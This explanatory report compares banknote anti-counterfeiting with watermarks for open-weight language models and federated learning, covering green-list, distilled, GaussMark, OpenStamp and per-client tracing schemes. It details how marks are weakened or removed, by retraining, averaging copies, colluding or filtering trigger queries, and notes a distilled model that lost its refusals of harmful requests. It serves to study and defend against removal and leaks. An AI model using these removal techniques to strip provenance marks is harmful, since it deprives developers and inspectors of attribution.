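Banknote testing concentrates on copying because a missing feature already exposes a counterfeit. Central Banking's *To play the counterfeiter* describes a laboratory in Copenhagen where central banks try to imitate the features they use or plan to use. Eight central banks founded it after colour copiers and scanners became widespread in the 1980s, and six more joined later. Victoria Cleland, then in charge of the Bank of England's notes, said such work should establish how long a forgery takes, what it costs, which equipment it needs and how authentic it looks.

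A test of removal would measure how much computing and data it takes to make the mark undetectable, and how much worse the model becomes. A feature can do very well on Cleland's questions and badly on this test. For example, a secret statistical pattern may be impossible to reproduce but still be erased by an ordinary round of retraining.

### What secrecy can and cannot prevent

Secrecy defends well against copying because a forger has to reproduce a specific feature. A forger who does not know which material the sensor detects cannot buy it, is very unlikely to produce it by changing the paper at random, and cannot practise on the central bank's sorting machines. The only ways around this are to reuse genuine material or to learn the secret from a leak.

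Secrecy also protects a watermark against targeted removal. Anyone who knew the secret trigger words in the *VertMark* design would know which few rows of numbers to change. In the counting design for text, someone with the key could replace just enough green tokens to bring the count below the threshold. Someone without the secret has to change much more of the text or model, and risks damaging it more.

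But a holder can erase a mark without finding it. In the counting design, a marked text of 200 tokens has about 100 green ones, 50 more than expected by chance. If the holder trains the model further, without knowing which tokens are green, and only a fifth of that surplus remains, a text of the same length has about 60 green tokens. This is below the threshold of 65, so most such texts pass as unmarked. A counterfeiter can't succeed in a similar way, because blurring or reshuffling a banknote does not add a missing feature.

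A weakened mark is easier to detect in longer texts. In 800 tokens, about 200 are green by chance, and the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is about 229. If a fifth of the mark's surplus of green tokens remains, a marked text has about 240 green tokens in total, so the detector still catches most such texts. Weakening a mark is therefore not always enough to remove it, and a developer has a better chance of detecting it with many texts from one source than with a single paragraph. How much retraining weakens real watermarks has to be measured.

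Without the key or access to a detector, the holder of the weights also has no direct way to tell whether retraining has removed the mark. A cautious holder may retrain for longer than necessary and end up with a worse model. This is a benefit of keeping the key secret, and the issuer loses much of it by offering an unrestricted detection service.

Even so, someone with a private copy of the weights has two advantages over a counterfeiter. They can experiment as often as they like before publishing anything, while a counterfeiter risks arrest each time a forged note changes hands. They also need to remove the mark only once, because after they put the cleaned weights online, everyone who downloads them gets an unmarked model, whereas a counterfeiter has to make and pass every note.

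### Treating unmarked text as suspect

A central bank can treat any note without a security thread as suspect because it makes all the genuine notes and the law forbids anyone else to make them. Applying the same rule to text would mean that removing a mark gained the holder nothing, since the cleaned text would fail inspection, but no one has the monopoly on writing that the rule depends on.

For the rule to be fair, every legitimate text would need a mark, including text that people write themselves. Phones and word processors would have to certify that a person had typed the words. Inspectors would need exceptions for handwriting, old documents and anyone whose software did not support the system. Developers in other countries and publishers of open-weight models would also have to take part. In the example above, before any removal, people wrote 500 of the 730 texts with no detectable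 mark. Treating all 730 as suspect would mean accusing about two innocent writers for every AI text caught.

The rule would also give someone with an AI-written essay a reason to seek the mark of human authorship, perhaps by retyping the essay on a certified device. The device would correctly record that a person had pressed the keys, so the mark would be valid. The threat would again be copying rather than removal, and a secret pattern could not prevent this form of copying.

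An issuer-held feature would not suit a system in which readers are meant to distrust unmarked text either. Readers would need to check for the mark themselves, much as shoppers check the public features of a note, because they can't send every email and news article to a central inspector. Even a public check fails when people don't bother to make it. Some shops accept altered-design notes, which lack every security feature and are printed with a statement that they are not money.

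The default works better where one organisation produces everything that should count as genuine. A company can put a digital signature on its announcements and tell customers to ignore unsigned ones. Anyone can verify the signature with a public key, but only the company can create it. The signature protects customers against impostors, but it does not identify AI text that circulates under somebody else's name or under no name.

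A designer of a compulsory watermark for open weights should therefore put resistance to removal ahead of resistance to copying. Copying still matters because a forged mark could lead an inspector to blame the wrong developer. The two aims can conflict. For example, a text watermark that survives heavy editing stays on the text even after someone has changed its meaning.

The closest counterparts to the banknote attacks are these:

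| Attack on banknotes | What usually exposes it | Nearest counterpart for models |
|---|---|---|
| Crude or altered-design notes | A look at the public features | None: text with no mark already passes as human writing |
| Raised or bleached notes | A watermark that is missing or shows the wrong portrait | Editing marked text so that the mark vouches for words the model did not write |
| Composite notes made from two bleached notes | Careful inspection or a sorting machine | Mixing marked passages with other text |
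| Imitated ultraviolet features | Other public features or the central bank's machines | Adjusting a text until a publicly available detector accepts it as marked |
| Supernotes | An experienced cash handler, the Federal Reserve or the Secret Service | Marking text with a stolen or reconstructed key |
| Defeating the blocks in printers and scanners | The finished note's missing features | Running open weights without the software that adds the watermark |
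| Covering a "MovieMoney" label | The note's missing security features | Deleting a visible "written by AI" label |
| Washing security ink off stolen notes | Traces of ink, faded colours or damaged features | Retraining or merging weights to weaken the mark |
| None: each forged note has to be made and passed separately | Not applicable | Publishing one cleaned copy of the weights for everyone to use |

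## Embedding a mark in the weights

The developer of an open-weight model has one chance to add an output mark, because nobody can recall the copies after release. The mark has to appear in the model's output under whatever sampling code the holder runs, without making the model noticeably worse. Some methods train the model until it produces marked text on its own, and others edit the weights directly. Several of these methods start from a scheme designed for models that stay on the developer's servers.

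### The green-list scheme

The counting design described earlier is a version of the green-list scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). It works on logits, the raw scores that a model calculates for every token before turning them into probabilities. If token k has logit l_k, its probability is exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over the whole vocabulary. For each new token, the sampling code goes through four steps:

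1. It feeds the preceding token and the secret key into a hash function, which returns a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to select a fraction γ of the vocabulary as green tokens.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's share by e^δ before rescaling. Suppose a sentence begins "The committee rejected the", the model considers only four continuations, and "proposal" is the only green one. With δ = 1, the invented probabilities change like this:

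| Next word | Original probability | Marked probability |
|---|---|---|
| plan | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| proposal (green) | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| idea | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| offer | 0.10 | 0.07 |

"Proposal" is now the most likely word, but a reader would not find it odd. The same δ has very little effect when the next word is obvious. If the model gives "Obama" a 98% chance after "Barack" and the green tokens have 1% between them, the mark raises their share to only 2.7%. This protects the quality of the text but weakens the mark in predictable text, such as computer code or a famous quotation.

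If G of the T tokens in a text are green, the detector's score is z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)), the number of standard deviations the count is above what chance would produce. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a marked passage of 36 tokens with γ = 0.25. It has 28 green tokens, where chance would give 9 on average. The probability of that in unmarked text is about 6 in 100 trillion.

In a larger test with 200-token texts, half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, the detector found 98.4% of the marked texts at a threshold that only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts should pass. The texts it missed were mostly predictable passages, typically ones the model had memorised from human writing. Repetition can cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an unmarked article that repeats the name many times looks marked, so the detector should count each pair of tokens only once.

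The scheme is still in use. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) describes a version that hashes several preceding tokens and calculates an exact p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. The detector needs only the text and the key, so it runs quickly and takes little compute. But the sampling code computes the hash, and the weights can't easily do the same. To put the mark in the weights, a developer has to train the model to imitate the hash's results or replace the hash with something simpler.

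### Teaching a model to write marked text

In watermark distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher whose sampling code adds the mark. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, used the open model Llama 2 7B as both teacher and student. In the logit-based version, the two models read ordinary text, and training moves the student's probabilities at every position towards the teacher's marked ones. In the notation used earlier, it minimises the average of

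D_KL( f(p_teacher(· | x), x, ξ) ‖ p_student(· | x) ),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the sampling-based version, the teacher first writes 640,000 marked passages and the student trains on them as it would on any other text.

The released student writes marked text under ordinary sampling, and the developer checks texts for the mark with the original key. When the green list depended on one preceding token and δ was 2, the median p-value was 7 × 10⁻⁹ for the logit-based student and 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the sampling-based one. The teacher's text had a much lower value, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but all three are far below any threshold an inspector would use.

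When the green list depended on the two preceding tokens, the students barely learned it. The median p-value was 0.1, and training the logit-based student five times as long reduced it only to 0.012. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a student has to learn 32,000 green lists if they depend on one token and about a billion if they depend on two. This is a problem for secrecy, because rules that are simpler for a model to learn are also easier for an outsider to work out from its text.

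Gu and colleagues measured text quality by perplexity, which is lower when a larger model assigns the text a higher probability. Lower values usually mean more fluent writing, although repetitive text also scores low. Unmarked text from Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 11.8, the teacher's marked text 16.5, and the students' text 17.6 and 19.2. Most of the increase therefore came from the mark rather than from teaching it to the students.

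Distillation can also copy a mark. Gu and colleagues trained a different model on marked answers from Llama 2-Chat, which had refused every harmful request in their test. The imitation gave harmful answers to 71% of the requests, and the median p-value of those answers was 0.002, so a detector could easily attribute them to Llama 2-Chat. Gloaguen and colleagues consider such forgery less important for open models, because anyone with the marked weights can already get harmful marked text from the model itself. For these models, a detected mark is evidence of which model wrote a text, but little evidence of whether the model's developer did anything wrong.

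If the student learns the green lists imperfectly, the mark is also harder to detect, because the detector still tests for the original lists. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the rule along with the student. The rule is a small network that chooses which tokens to favour based on the preceding ten words. During training, the student learns to follow the network's choices, while the network adjusts towards patterns that the student can learn. The network could make the student's task trivial by favouring no tokens, so extra terms in the training objective penalise that. After training, the developer keeps the network and the unmarked teacher private.

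On LLaMA3-8B, this method detected 92% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 83% for a distilled green list. Its text also had a lower median perplexity, 4.2 against 4.9, with 3.6 for the unmarked model. Xue and colleagues then marked three models separately and ran each detector on text from all three. Each detected 91% to 92% of its own model's texts and flagged at most 1.3% of the others'. If many developers had to mark their models, an inspector would need to tell their marks apart in this way.

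The method worked less well on an AI agent, a model that works through a task in several steps. The detector found 82% of the agent's marked final answers, and the agent's accuracy fell by 8.4% relative to the unmarked version.

### GaussMark's secret noise

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) marks a model without training it, by adding a small random number to each entry of one weight matrix in one layer. The developer draws noise ξ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², adds it to the original entries θ, and releases the model with θ + ξ. The noise is the detection key. The altered model runs at the same speed and in the same software as the original.

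The noise favours no particular list of words, so the detector can't count green tokens. Instead, it calculates the gradient of log p_θ(y | x), where y is the text and x is the prompt that led to it. The gradient gives, for each weight, how much a small increase would raise or lower the probability of this text. If the marked model wrote the text, the noise probably helped to make it likely, so the noise and the gradient should point in slightly similar directions. The score measures how well they line up:

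ψ = ⟨ξ, ∇ log p_θ(y | x)⟩ / (σ ‖∇ log p_θ(y | x)‖).

For any text written independently of the noise, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, so a score above 2.33 occurs 1% of the time, whether a person or another company's model wrote the text. Few detectors offer this guarantee, which is valuable when a false accusation would do serious harm. However, it covers only false alarms, so a mark may still be too weak to detect.

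The developer has to choose σ and the layer by trial and error. Too little noise is hard to detect, while too much damages the model and eventually makes the detector less accurate. Phi3.5-Mini, whose text is more predictable, was harder to mark than the other two models in the tests. The basic detector needs the prompt, which an inspector rarely has. When Block and colleagues altered or removed the beginning of the combined prompt and text, detection got worse mainly because less text was left to test.

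The mark had little effect on the models' abilities. Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 63.0% to 61.1%, while Mistral-7B and Phi3.5-Mini scored slightly higher with the mark than without it. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. When another model compared answers from the marked and unmarked versions of Llama, it chose the marked version 45% of the time, just below the 46% to 54% range found when the unmarked model was compared with itself. *MarkTune*, a later method, is designed to improve the balance between detection and quality by making finer changes to the weights.

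### How OpenStamp builds a green list into the last layer

*OpenStamp*, from August 2026, describes a method that uses a green list again but edits the weights directly. It changes only the unembedding layer, a matrix U with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The rest of the model turns the text so far into a hidden state h, a list of d numbers, and multiplying U by h gives the logits, Uh. The developer replaces U with U + ΔW, so the model produces Uh + ΔWh. The added term, ΔWh, raises the logits of favoured tokens, as δ does in the original scheme.

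A matrix multiplication cannot hash the preceding token. OpenStamp therefore uses a fixed set of L green lists (254 in the main tests) and chooses among them according to the meaning of the text so far. The offset is a product of three matrices, ΔW = GSP, which act on the hidden state from right to left:

- P, the projection matrix, rearranges the hidden state so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. A paraphrase then tends to lead to the same green list as the original wording. The developers trained P on 1.5 million examples, using a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences as numbers.
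- S, the selector matrix, turns the rearranged state into L selection weights, one for each list. To train it, the developers sorted many states into L clusters and fitted S to point each state to its own cluster.
- G, the green-list matrix, has a column for each list and a row for each token. An entry is δ if a secret seed puts the token on that list, and 0 if it does not.

The product has the same shape as U, so the developer can add the two and publish only the sum. The model gains no extra component and needs no extra computation.

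S usually gives some weight to several lists at once. In the committee example, suppose it gives 0.8 to a list that contains "proposal" and 0.2 to a list that contains "offer". With δ = 1, the logit of "proposal" rises by 0.8 and that of "offer" by 0.2. The probability of "proposal" rises from 0.30 to 0.48, while "plan" falls from 0.40 to 0.29, "idea" from 0.20 to 0.14 and "offer" from 0.10 to 0.09. "Offer" becomes less likely despite its small boost because "proposal" gains much more.

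The detector uses a log-likelihood ratio. It calculates how probable each token is under the marked and the original model, takes the natural logarithm of the ratio and averages over the T tokens:

LLR(x) = (1/T) Σ log [ p_marked(x_t | x_<t) / p_original(x_t | x_<t) ].

Here x_<t means the tokens before position t. Suppose the sentence continues "proposal because of cost", with these invented probabilities:

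| Token | Original model | Marked model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| proposal | 0.30 | 0.48 | +0.47 |
| because | 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.34 |
| of | 0.60 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| cost | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.29 |
| Average | | | +0.12 |

Four tokens are weak evidence, since choosing "plan" instead of "proposal" would have contributed −0.33. But the first position contributes +0.07 on average if the marked model chooses the word and −0.07 if the original does. Over 200 similar tokens, the average contribution would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so the test would rarely confuse the two models' texts.

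The log-likelihood ratio detected all the marked texts at false-positive rates of both 1% and 0.1%. When the developers instead picked the strongest list at each position and counted its tokens, they detected 86% at the 1% rate and 51% at the 0.1% rate, because a simple count loses information that the ratio keeps.

Unlike GaussMark's score, the ratio has no fixed distribution for unmarked text. Its typical value depends on who or what wrote the text, so the developer has to set the threshold using samples. The main tests used human-written passages as the unmarked text, so their false-positive rate may not hold for another AI model's writing.

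### Who holds the original layer

OpenStamp's security depends on the developer keeping the original output layer private. Anyone with both versions of the layer could subtract one from the other and obtain ΔW. The developer therefore publishes the marked model and offers detection as a service:

| Item | Developer | Holder of the weights | Person with a suspect text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked output layer, U + ΔW | Has it | Has it | Does not need it |
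| Original output layer, U | Has it | Does not have it | Does not have it |
| Secret seed and the matrices G, S and P | Has them | Does not have them | Does not have them |
| Detector | Runs it | Can use it only through the service | Sends the text and receives a result |

OpenStamp is the closest technical match to an issuer-held feature on a banknote. Someone with the weights has the marked layer but not the original to compare it with, just as someone with a note has the secret material but not the central bank's sensor. OpenStamp also has the drawbacks of a detection service.

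If the original layer U leaks, anyone who obtains it can easily remove the mark by putting U back into the model, with no loss of quality.

For the same reason, OpenStamp can't protect a model whose original weights are already public. Its developers released marked versions of four popular open models, which help other researchers test the method, but a user who wants unmarked text can download the originals. The same is true of any watermark embedded in weights, including those made by distillation or GaussMark. A developer has to add the mark before the first release and never publish the unmarked version.

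### Detection and quality before anyone changes the weights

To compare the methods, OpenStamp's developers gave each marked model the first 50 tokens of 500 news articles and had it write the next 200. The detectors did not see the opening tokens. The comparison included a scheme by Christ and colleagues that adds noise to the output layer's bias, a fixed adjustment to each token's logit. These are the true-positive rates at 1% false positives:

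| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100% |
| Noise in the output bias | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Distilled green list | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| GaussMark | 84.6% | 74.6% |

The three methods that look almost equally good here reduce text quality by different amounts. A developer can make any of these marks easier to detect by making it stronger, but a stronger mark makes the text worse. When OpenStamp's developers compared the methods on Llama-2-7B at a similar perplexity of about 13.3, OpenStamp detected at least 99.9% of the texts, the bias noise about 87%, and GaussMark and the distilled green list only 45% to 55%.

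Part of this lead comes from the detector, not the mark. When *OpenStamp* applied the log-likelihood ratio to GaussMark's texts, detection at 0.1% false positives rose from 74% to 92% on Llama-2-7B and from 35% to 57% on Mistral-7B. A developer using GaussMark could therefore detect many more marked texts by giving up its guaranteed false-positive rate.

OpenStamp's near-perfect detection also held for scientific papers and books. Python code was harder to detect, as expected for such predictable text. At 0.1% false positives, the detector found 92% of the code from Llama-2-7B and 84% from Mistral-7B. With the distilled green list, the rates were only 13% and 20%.

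The marked models did about as well as the originals on three standard tests of reasoning and reading. But OpenStamp raised perplexity on all four additional models tested. For phi-4 it went from 6.2 to 7.1, while for the small model SmolLM2-1.7B it went from 20.3 to 29.9, an increase of nearly half. A mark that makes a model choose less likely words will raise perplexity even if readers don't notice, so these increases may overstate the harm. Still, they suggest that settings that work on one model may do more harm to another.

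Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B date from 2023 and are much smaller than the best open models of 2026. Block and colleagues' theory suggests that larger models should be easier to mark because they have more weights in which to hide a signal. But models trained to follow instructions tend to write more predictable text, which makes marking harder.

Similar marks are possible in image generators that build a picture from a sequence of tokens, each standing for a small visual pattern, much as a language model builds a sentence. Many image generators don't use tokens and need other methods. Xue and colleagues put a mark in the weights of a token-based generator. Their detector found 90% of marked images at a 1% false-positive rate, while a standard measure of image quality worsened by 4.6%. An audio generator that uses tokens could in principle carry the same kind of mark, but the detector would have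 to recover the tokens from the finished sound, and compression or re-recording could change them.

### In the paper or printed on top

A banknote's secret material can be part of the paper or printed on top of it. Someone might scrape or wash off a printed mark, but removing a material from the fibres without destroying the note is much harder. One might hope that a mark in a model's weights would be similarly hard to remove without ruining the model.

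A generation-time watermark is like a mark printed on top of a banknote, because the model's holder can leave the watermark off and keep the whole model. The bias-noise scheme has a similar weakness, since most open models have no output bias and a holder can switch off the added one. GaussMark, OpenStamp and distillation all change matrices that the model already needs, so the holder can't remove the mark without altering those matrices.

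Crudely altering the weights that carry the mark can ruin the model. OpenStamp's developers tested an attacker who resets the entire output layer and trains a new one. The marked model had a perplexity of 15.1, while the model with the new layer had a perplexity of about 78,500 after training on 80 million tokens and 352 after 800 million. This doesn't show that the model needs the mark, because the reset removed the whole output layer, which the model needs to work well. Someone who has the model can also start from the working layer and change it gradually.

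In *WAPITI*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to tie the mark more directly to the model's abilities. They used models fine-tuned for a particular skill, such as mathematics. Distilling a mark into the mathematics model reduced its test score to nearly zero. They therefore distilled the mark into the general model that had been fine-tuned to make it, calculated how the weights had changed, and added that change to the mathematics model. This preserved the model's skill. As with OpenStamp, the developer has to keep the change secret, because anyone who knew it could subtract it.

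They then simulated an attacker who trains the marked model further on ordinary web text. After 400 steps, the mark had become much weaker, but so had the skill, in both a mathematics model and a question-answering model. Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't remove the mark without losing the skill. But training on general text can make any specialised model forget its specialty, marked or not. Showing that the mark was responsible for the loss of skill would require training an unmarked mathematics model in the same way and checking whether it kept its skill. An attacker could also train on mathematics instead of web text.

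But in the same experiments, Chen and colleagues also found that the change that added the mark was almost orthogonal, or at right angles, to the change that had given the model its skill. Such changes interfere with each other very little, which would explain why the mark did not harm the model's mathematical ability. Block and colleagues likewise expect GaussMark's noise to be nearly orthogonal to the part of a layer that matters most. If a mark can be added without affecting the model's abilities, an attacker may also be able to remove it without affecting them.

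None of these schemes has been shown to tie the mark to the model's abilities. In each case the developer started with an unmarked model that could do everything the marked one can, so the abilities don't depend on the mark. A holder who wants to remove the mark has to get back to that model, or to another unmarked one that is about as good, without knowing what the developer changed.

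## Renewing the mark from a server while clients train the model

A developer that runs a federated learning server can repair its mark each time it sends out new weights. But a dishonest client can keep a copy of the model and sell it. Most marks for federated learning are therefore ownership watermarks, meant to show where a leaked copy came from.

### Repairing the mark after every round

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning*, credit *WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020) with the first watermark for federated learning. The mark is a set of 100 trigger images with secret labels. Each image is random noise with a pattern on top, and images with the same pattern share a label, such as "airplane". Nothing in an unmarked model's training links that pattern to airplanes. The developer can make these images without seeing the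 clients' data.

The server goes through four steps:

1. Before the first round, it trains the new model on the trigger images until the model gives all of them their secret labels.
2. It sends the model to a selection of clients, which train it on their own data and send it back.
3. It averages the versions it receives.
4. It trains the average on the trigger images again, until the model labels at least 98% of them as intended or has gone through them 100 times. The result goes out to clients in the next round.

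To test a suspect model, the developer runs the trigger images through it and counts how many receive their secret labels. Random guessing among ten categories would match about 10 out of 100. The threshold is 47, which random guessing would reach less than once in 18 quintillion tests.

Tekgul and colleagues tried this on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten categories). They used 100 clients with 500 or 600 images each and picked 10 clients at random in every round. After 100 to 250 rounds, the models gave about 99% of the trigger images their secret labels. The mark reduced accuracy by 0.17% and added 3.2% to the computation.

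Marking the model only at the start did not work. By the end of training, the models gave the secret label to 27% of the trigger images on MNIST and 15% on CIFAR-10, well below the threshold. The clients' data contains no trigger images, so their training does nothing to preserve the secret labels as each round changes the weights.

If the server adds the mark only at the end of training, a client can keep the model from the round before, which is almost as accurate and has no mark. WAFFLE instead renews the mark repeatedly during training. Its models passed the threshold after about ten rounds, before they had begun to improve at their real task, so any copy worth stealing carried the mark.

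### When clients pool their data

Tekgul and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it brought the model below the 47% threshold while reducing its accuracy by less than five percentage points. When a single client trained the final model on its own images for 100 more passes through the data, the attack failed, and the model still gave at least 88% of the trigger images their secret labels.

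Clients who combined their data did better. These are the smallest shares of clients that defeated the mark:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 50% | 50% |
| Setting small weights to zero, then retraining | 40% | 40% |
| Reconstructing the triggers and training the model to ignore them | 40% | 10% |

The 10% figure is the source of the claim that WAFFLE resists removal as long as no more than a tenth of the clients collude. On the CIFAR-10 models, however, one client acting alone already reduced the share of secret labels to between 25% and 35%, although the model's accuracy fell from about 86% to about 75%. A thief willing to accept that loss would need no partners. Ten clients together had enough data to limit the loss to just under five percentage points in two of the four training set-ups.

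A thief who offers the model through an online service can also leave the mark in place and block queries that look like trigger images. When Tekgul and colleagues gave every client an even mixture of images, one client's filter blocked 64% of the triggers and only 0.8% of ordinary images. About 36 triggers would get through, too few to reach the threshold of 47. When each client had images from only two categories, one client's filter blocked 53% of ordinary images, which would ruin the service. Tekgul and colleagues consider uneven data more realistic and conclude that such filters are not a practical concern. But the removal results in the table come from evenly mixed data, so the conclusions about removal and filtering rest on different conditions.

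The results also depend on how the clients behave. Tekgul and colleagues assume that clients use the training settings they receive and do not sabotage the shared model, because they want it to be accurate. They also assume that no client has enough data to train a good model alone, since such a client would have no reason to steal one. Opening several accounts doesn't help a client remove this mark, because it brings no new data, and organisations may be reluctant to pool sensitive records.

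These assumptions are more plausible for a keyboard app with millions of users than for a small group of institutions. In a federation of ten hospitals, the average hospital has 10% of the data, and that share was enough to defeat the mark on CIFAR-10.

The server must be honest as well. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* covers the reverse case, in which clients mark the model and a dishonest server tries to filter out their marks.

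### A different mark for every client

WAFFLE gives all the clients the same mark. If a copy leaks, the developer can show that it came from the federation but not who leaked it. To make leaks traceable, the server has to send each client a slightly different model. Averaging makes this difficult because it blends the clients' marks in every round.

In *Traceable Black-Box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid the blending by reserving 1% of the weights for the mark. Their method, TraMark, chooses the weights closest to zero, which usually matter least to the model's main task. The server averages the other 99% as usual but keeps each client's reserved weights separate and trains them on that client's own set of trigger images.

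In tests with ten clients on four image collections, the server matched 99.58% of the marked models to the right client, and average accuracy fell by 0.54 percentage points. In a test with 100 clients, the server traced every model. The server's work grows with the number of clients, but marking took only 0.67 seconds per client in each round.

TraMark starts marking only halfway through training, because the server can't identify the unimportant weights until the model is partly trained. A client that keeps a copy from the first half therefore has an unmarked model, though a less accurate one.

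To test for a leak, the server finds the label whose trigger images the suspect model recognises best and checks whether that label belongs to the suspected client. Some label always comes first, even in a model that nobody leaked. Xu and colleagues put the false-positive rate at one divided by the number of labels. For a model with ten categories that is 10%, which is far too high for an accusation without other evidence.

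*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces copies of language models. Like *VertMark*, it hides the mark in the table of word embeddings. The server first trains one embedding that makes the model add a set phrase to its answer. Before sending a copy to a client, the server assigns this embedding to a trigger word unique to that client, so it does not have to train a separate mark for each one. The clients train small add-on modules and leave the embeddings unchanged, so their ordinary training does not weaken the mark.

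With ten clients, the marked models responded to their own trigger words 95% to 100% of the time, and their accuracy was mostly within one or two points of an unmarked model's. But Zhao and colleagues assume that clients do not know about the mark and do not collude. Two clients' copies have the same embedding table except for their trigger words, so comparing them would reveal where the marks are. Llama-2-7B, one of the models tested, is also public, so a client who suspected a mark could compare its copy with the original.

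Marks that differ per client resemble the serial numbers on banknotes, and the closest match is *FedOT* (2026), a method for image generators. Each client's copy puts a string of bits into the images it makes. The first part of the string is the same for every client and identifies the federation's model, while the rest differs for each client. The server checks the shared part first and looks for the client only if that part matches. Because the images carry the mark, an inspector can trace an image to the copy that made it without access to the model. The mark identifies the client who received that copy, who may not be the person who made the image.

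Anyone can read a banknote's serial number, but it identifies the note, not the person who has it. It leads to a person only if someone recorded who received the note, as police do with ransom money. A server that marks each client's copy, by contrast, always has such a record, which reduces the clients' privacy. WAFFLE works with secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined result of many clients' training. TraMark requires the server to know which model belongs to which client, and Xu and colleagues accept this loss of anonymity in exchange for being able to find the leaker.

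### Clients who compare their copies

When clients' copies of the model carry different marks, clients can attack the marks by averaging their copies, a weakness that a shared mark does not have. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging just two copies destroys most of each client's mark while keeping the model accurate. This needs no training data and very little computation. A single client can also do it by joining the federation under two names. Fake accounts, which are useless against WAFFLE's shared mark, each provide another copy to average.

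BlackCATT gives all the clients the same 250 trigger images but assigns each client its own random label for every image. To trace a leaked model, the server shows it the images one at a time and keeps a score for each client. Suppose the model answers with a label that the server assigns to clients with probability p. The score of each client changes as follows:

- If the client's label matches the answer, its score rises by √((1 − p)/p).
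- If the label does not match, its score falls by √(p/(1 − p)).

A match on a rare label is strong evidence. With p = 0.01, it adds 9.9 points, while a mismatch subtracts only 0.1. With p = 0.5, either result changes the score by one point. An innocent client's score averages around zero because occasional large gains balance many small losses. The server accuses a client only if the client's score passes a threshold that should limit false accusations to one in a million.

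This scoring works only if the merged model still outputs one of the colluders' labels. To make that more likely, the server simulates collusion during training. It averages pairs of clients' copies and adjusts the marks so that each averaged model outputs one of the two clients' labels. It also adjusts the trigger images to make the marks easier to learn.

In tests with 20 clients, the server always identified at least one member of a colluding pair from the final model. With five colluders, it always succeeded on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, but missed 54% of the groups on CIFAR-10. When colluders also retrained the merged model on their combined data, the server was still likely to trace groups of up to three on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100.

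False accusations at a rate of one in a million are too rare to measure in a test of this size, so Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues relaxed the limit to one in ten. The server then accused an innocent client in at most 4.2% of the simulated leaks, and accused someone over an unrelated model in 8.4% of cases. Both rates are within the relaxed limit, which is encouraging but doesn't directly confirm that the method meets the stricter one. The method works only for classifiers so far, and the tests used evenly distributed data.

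Colluders can cheat without merging their models. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) considers companies that each host a different copy of a language model. They can run several copies on every question and withhold the answer when the copies disagree, because disagreement exposes a secret question that was put into only one of them. The paper's solution is to put each secret question into a random selection of the copies. In tests against three colluders, detection was nearly perfect with more than 2,048 questions in total, each with a 24.3% chance of being in any given copy. About 29 of 2,048 questions would then be in all three colluders' copies, and comparing answers would not expose them. An innocent company's copy would contain only about seven of those 29.

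Another defence is to make merged copies useless. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) takes this approach for copies that a developer hands out separately. The approach does not suit federated learning, because the server itself has to combine what the clients have learned. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues make this point about an earlier method of the same kind.

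### Copies the server no longer sees

The server can repair the mark in versions it has yet to send out, but not in copies that clients have already saved. Clients come back because the next version will probably be better, but this incentive weakens as training goes on. In one of the BlackCATT tests on CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 87.5% after 500 rounds and 87.6% after all 1,500, so a client that left after round 500 would have given up very little accuracy.

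Leaving early can also make a client harder to trace. After 250 rounds, the same model was 86.5% accurate, but the marks were not yet strong. When pairs of clients merged copies from that round, the server could identify none of them with its final set of trigger images, and it missed 63% of the pairs even with the set from round 250. By round 500, the marks were strong enough for the server to identify every pair with that round's trigger images, but it missed 20% with the final set. A server should therefore save old versions of its trigger images, though this may not help with copies taken before the marks are strong.

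Banknotes often return to the central bank because people want to deposit them, but a client has no similar reason to return its model after the last round of training.

A developer can avoid the problem by never handing over the whole model. In the split federated learning that Tang and colleagues study, each client has only a small first part of the model and the server keeps the rest, so a client that leaves cannot run the model on its own. But clients depend on the server for every answer, as customers of a closed model do.

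In ordinary federated learning, a client that leaves with the final weights is in the same position as anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. It can retrain its copy or merge it with other models indefinitely, and the server can no longer repair the mark.

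## What can be proved about removal

Researchers can test a mark only against the attacks they think of, while someone who has downloaded the weights can try anything. A proof can cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including ones nobody has invented yet. But training an equally good unmarked model from scratch would get around any mark, so every proof that a mark is unremovable has to assume that the person with the weights can't do this.

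### Removal as a game

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, define removal as a game between the issuer and an adversary, the holder who wants the mark gone:

1. The issuer draws a secret key.
2. The issuer picks an original model and uses the key to mark it.
3. The adversary receives the marked model and produces another model.
4. The adversary wins if the detector finds no mark in the new model and the new model is close enough in quality to the original.

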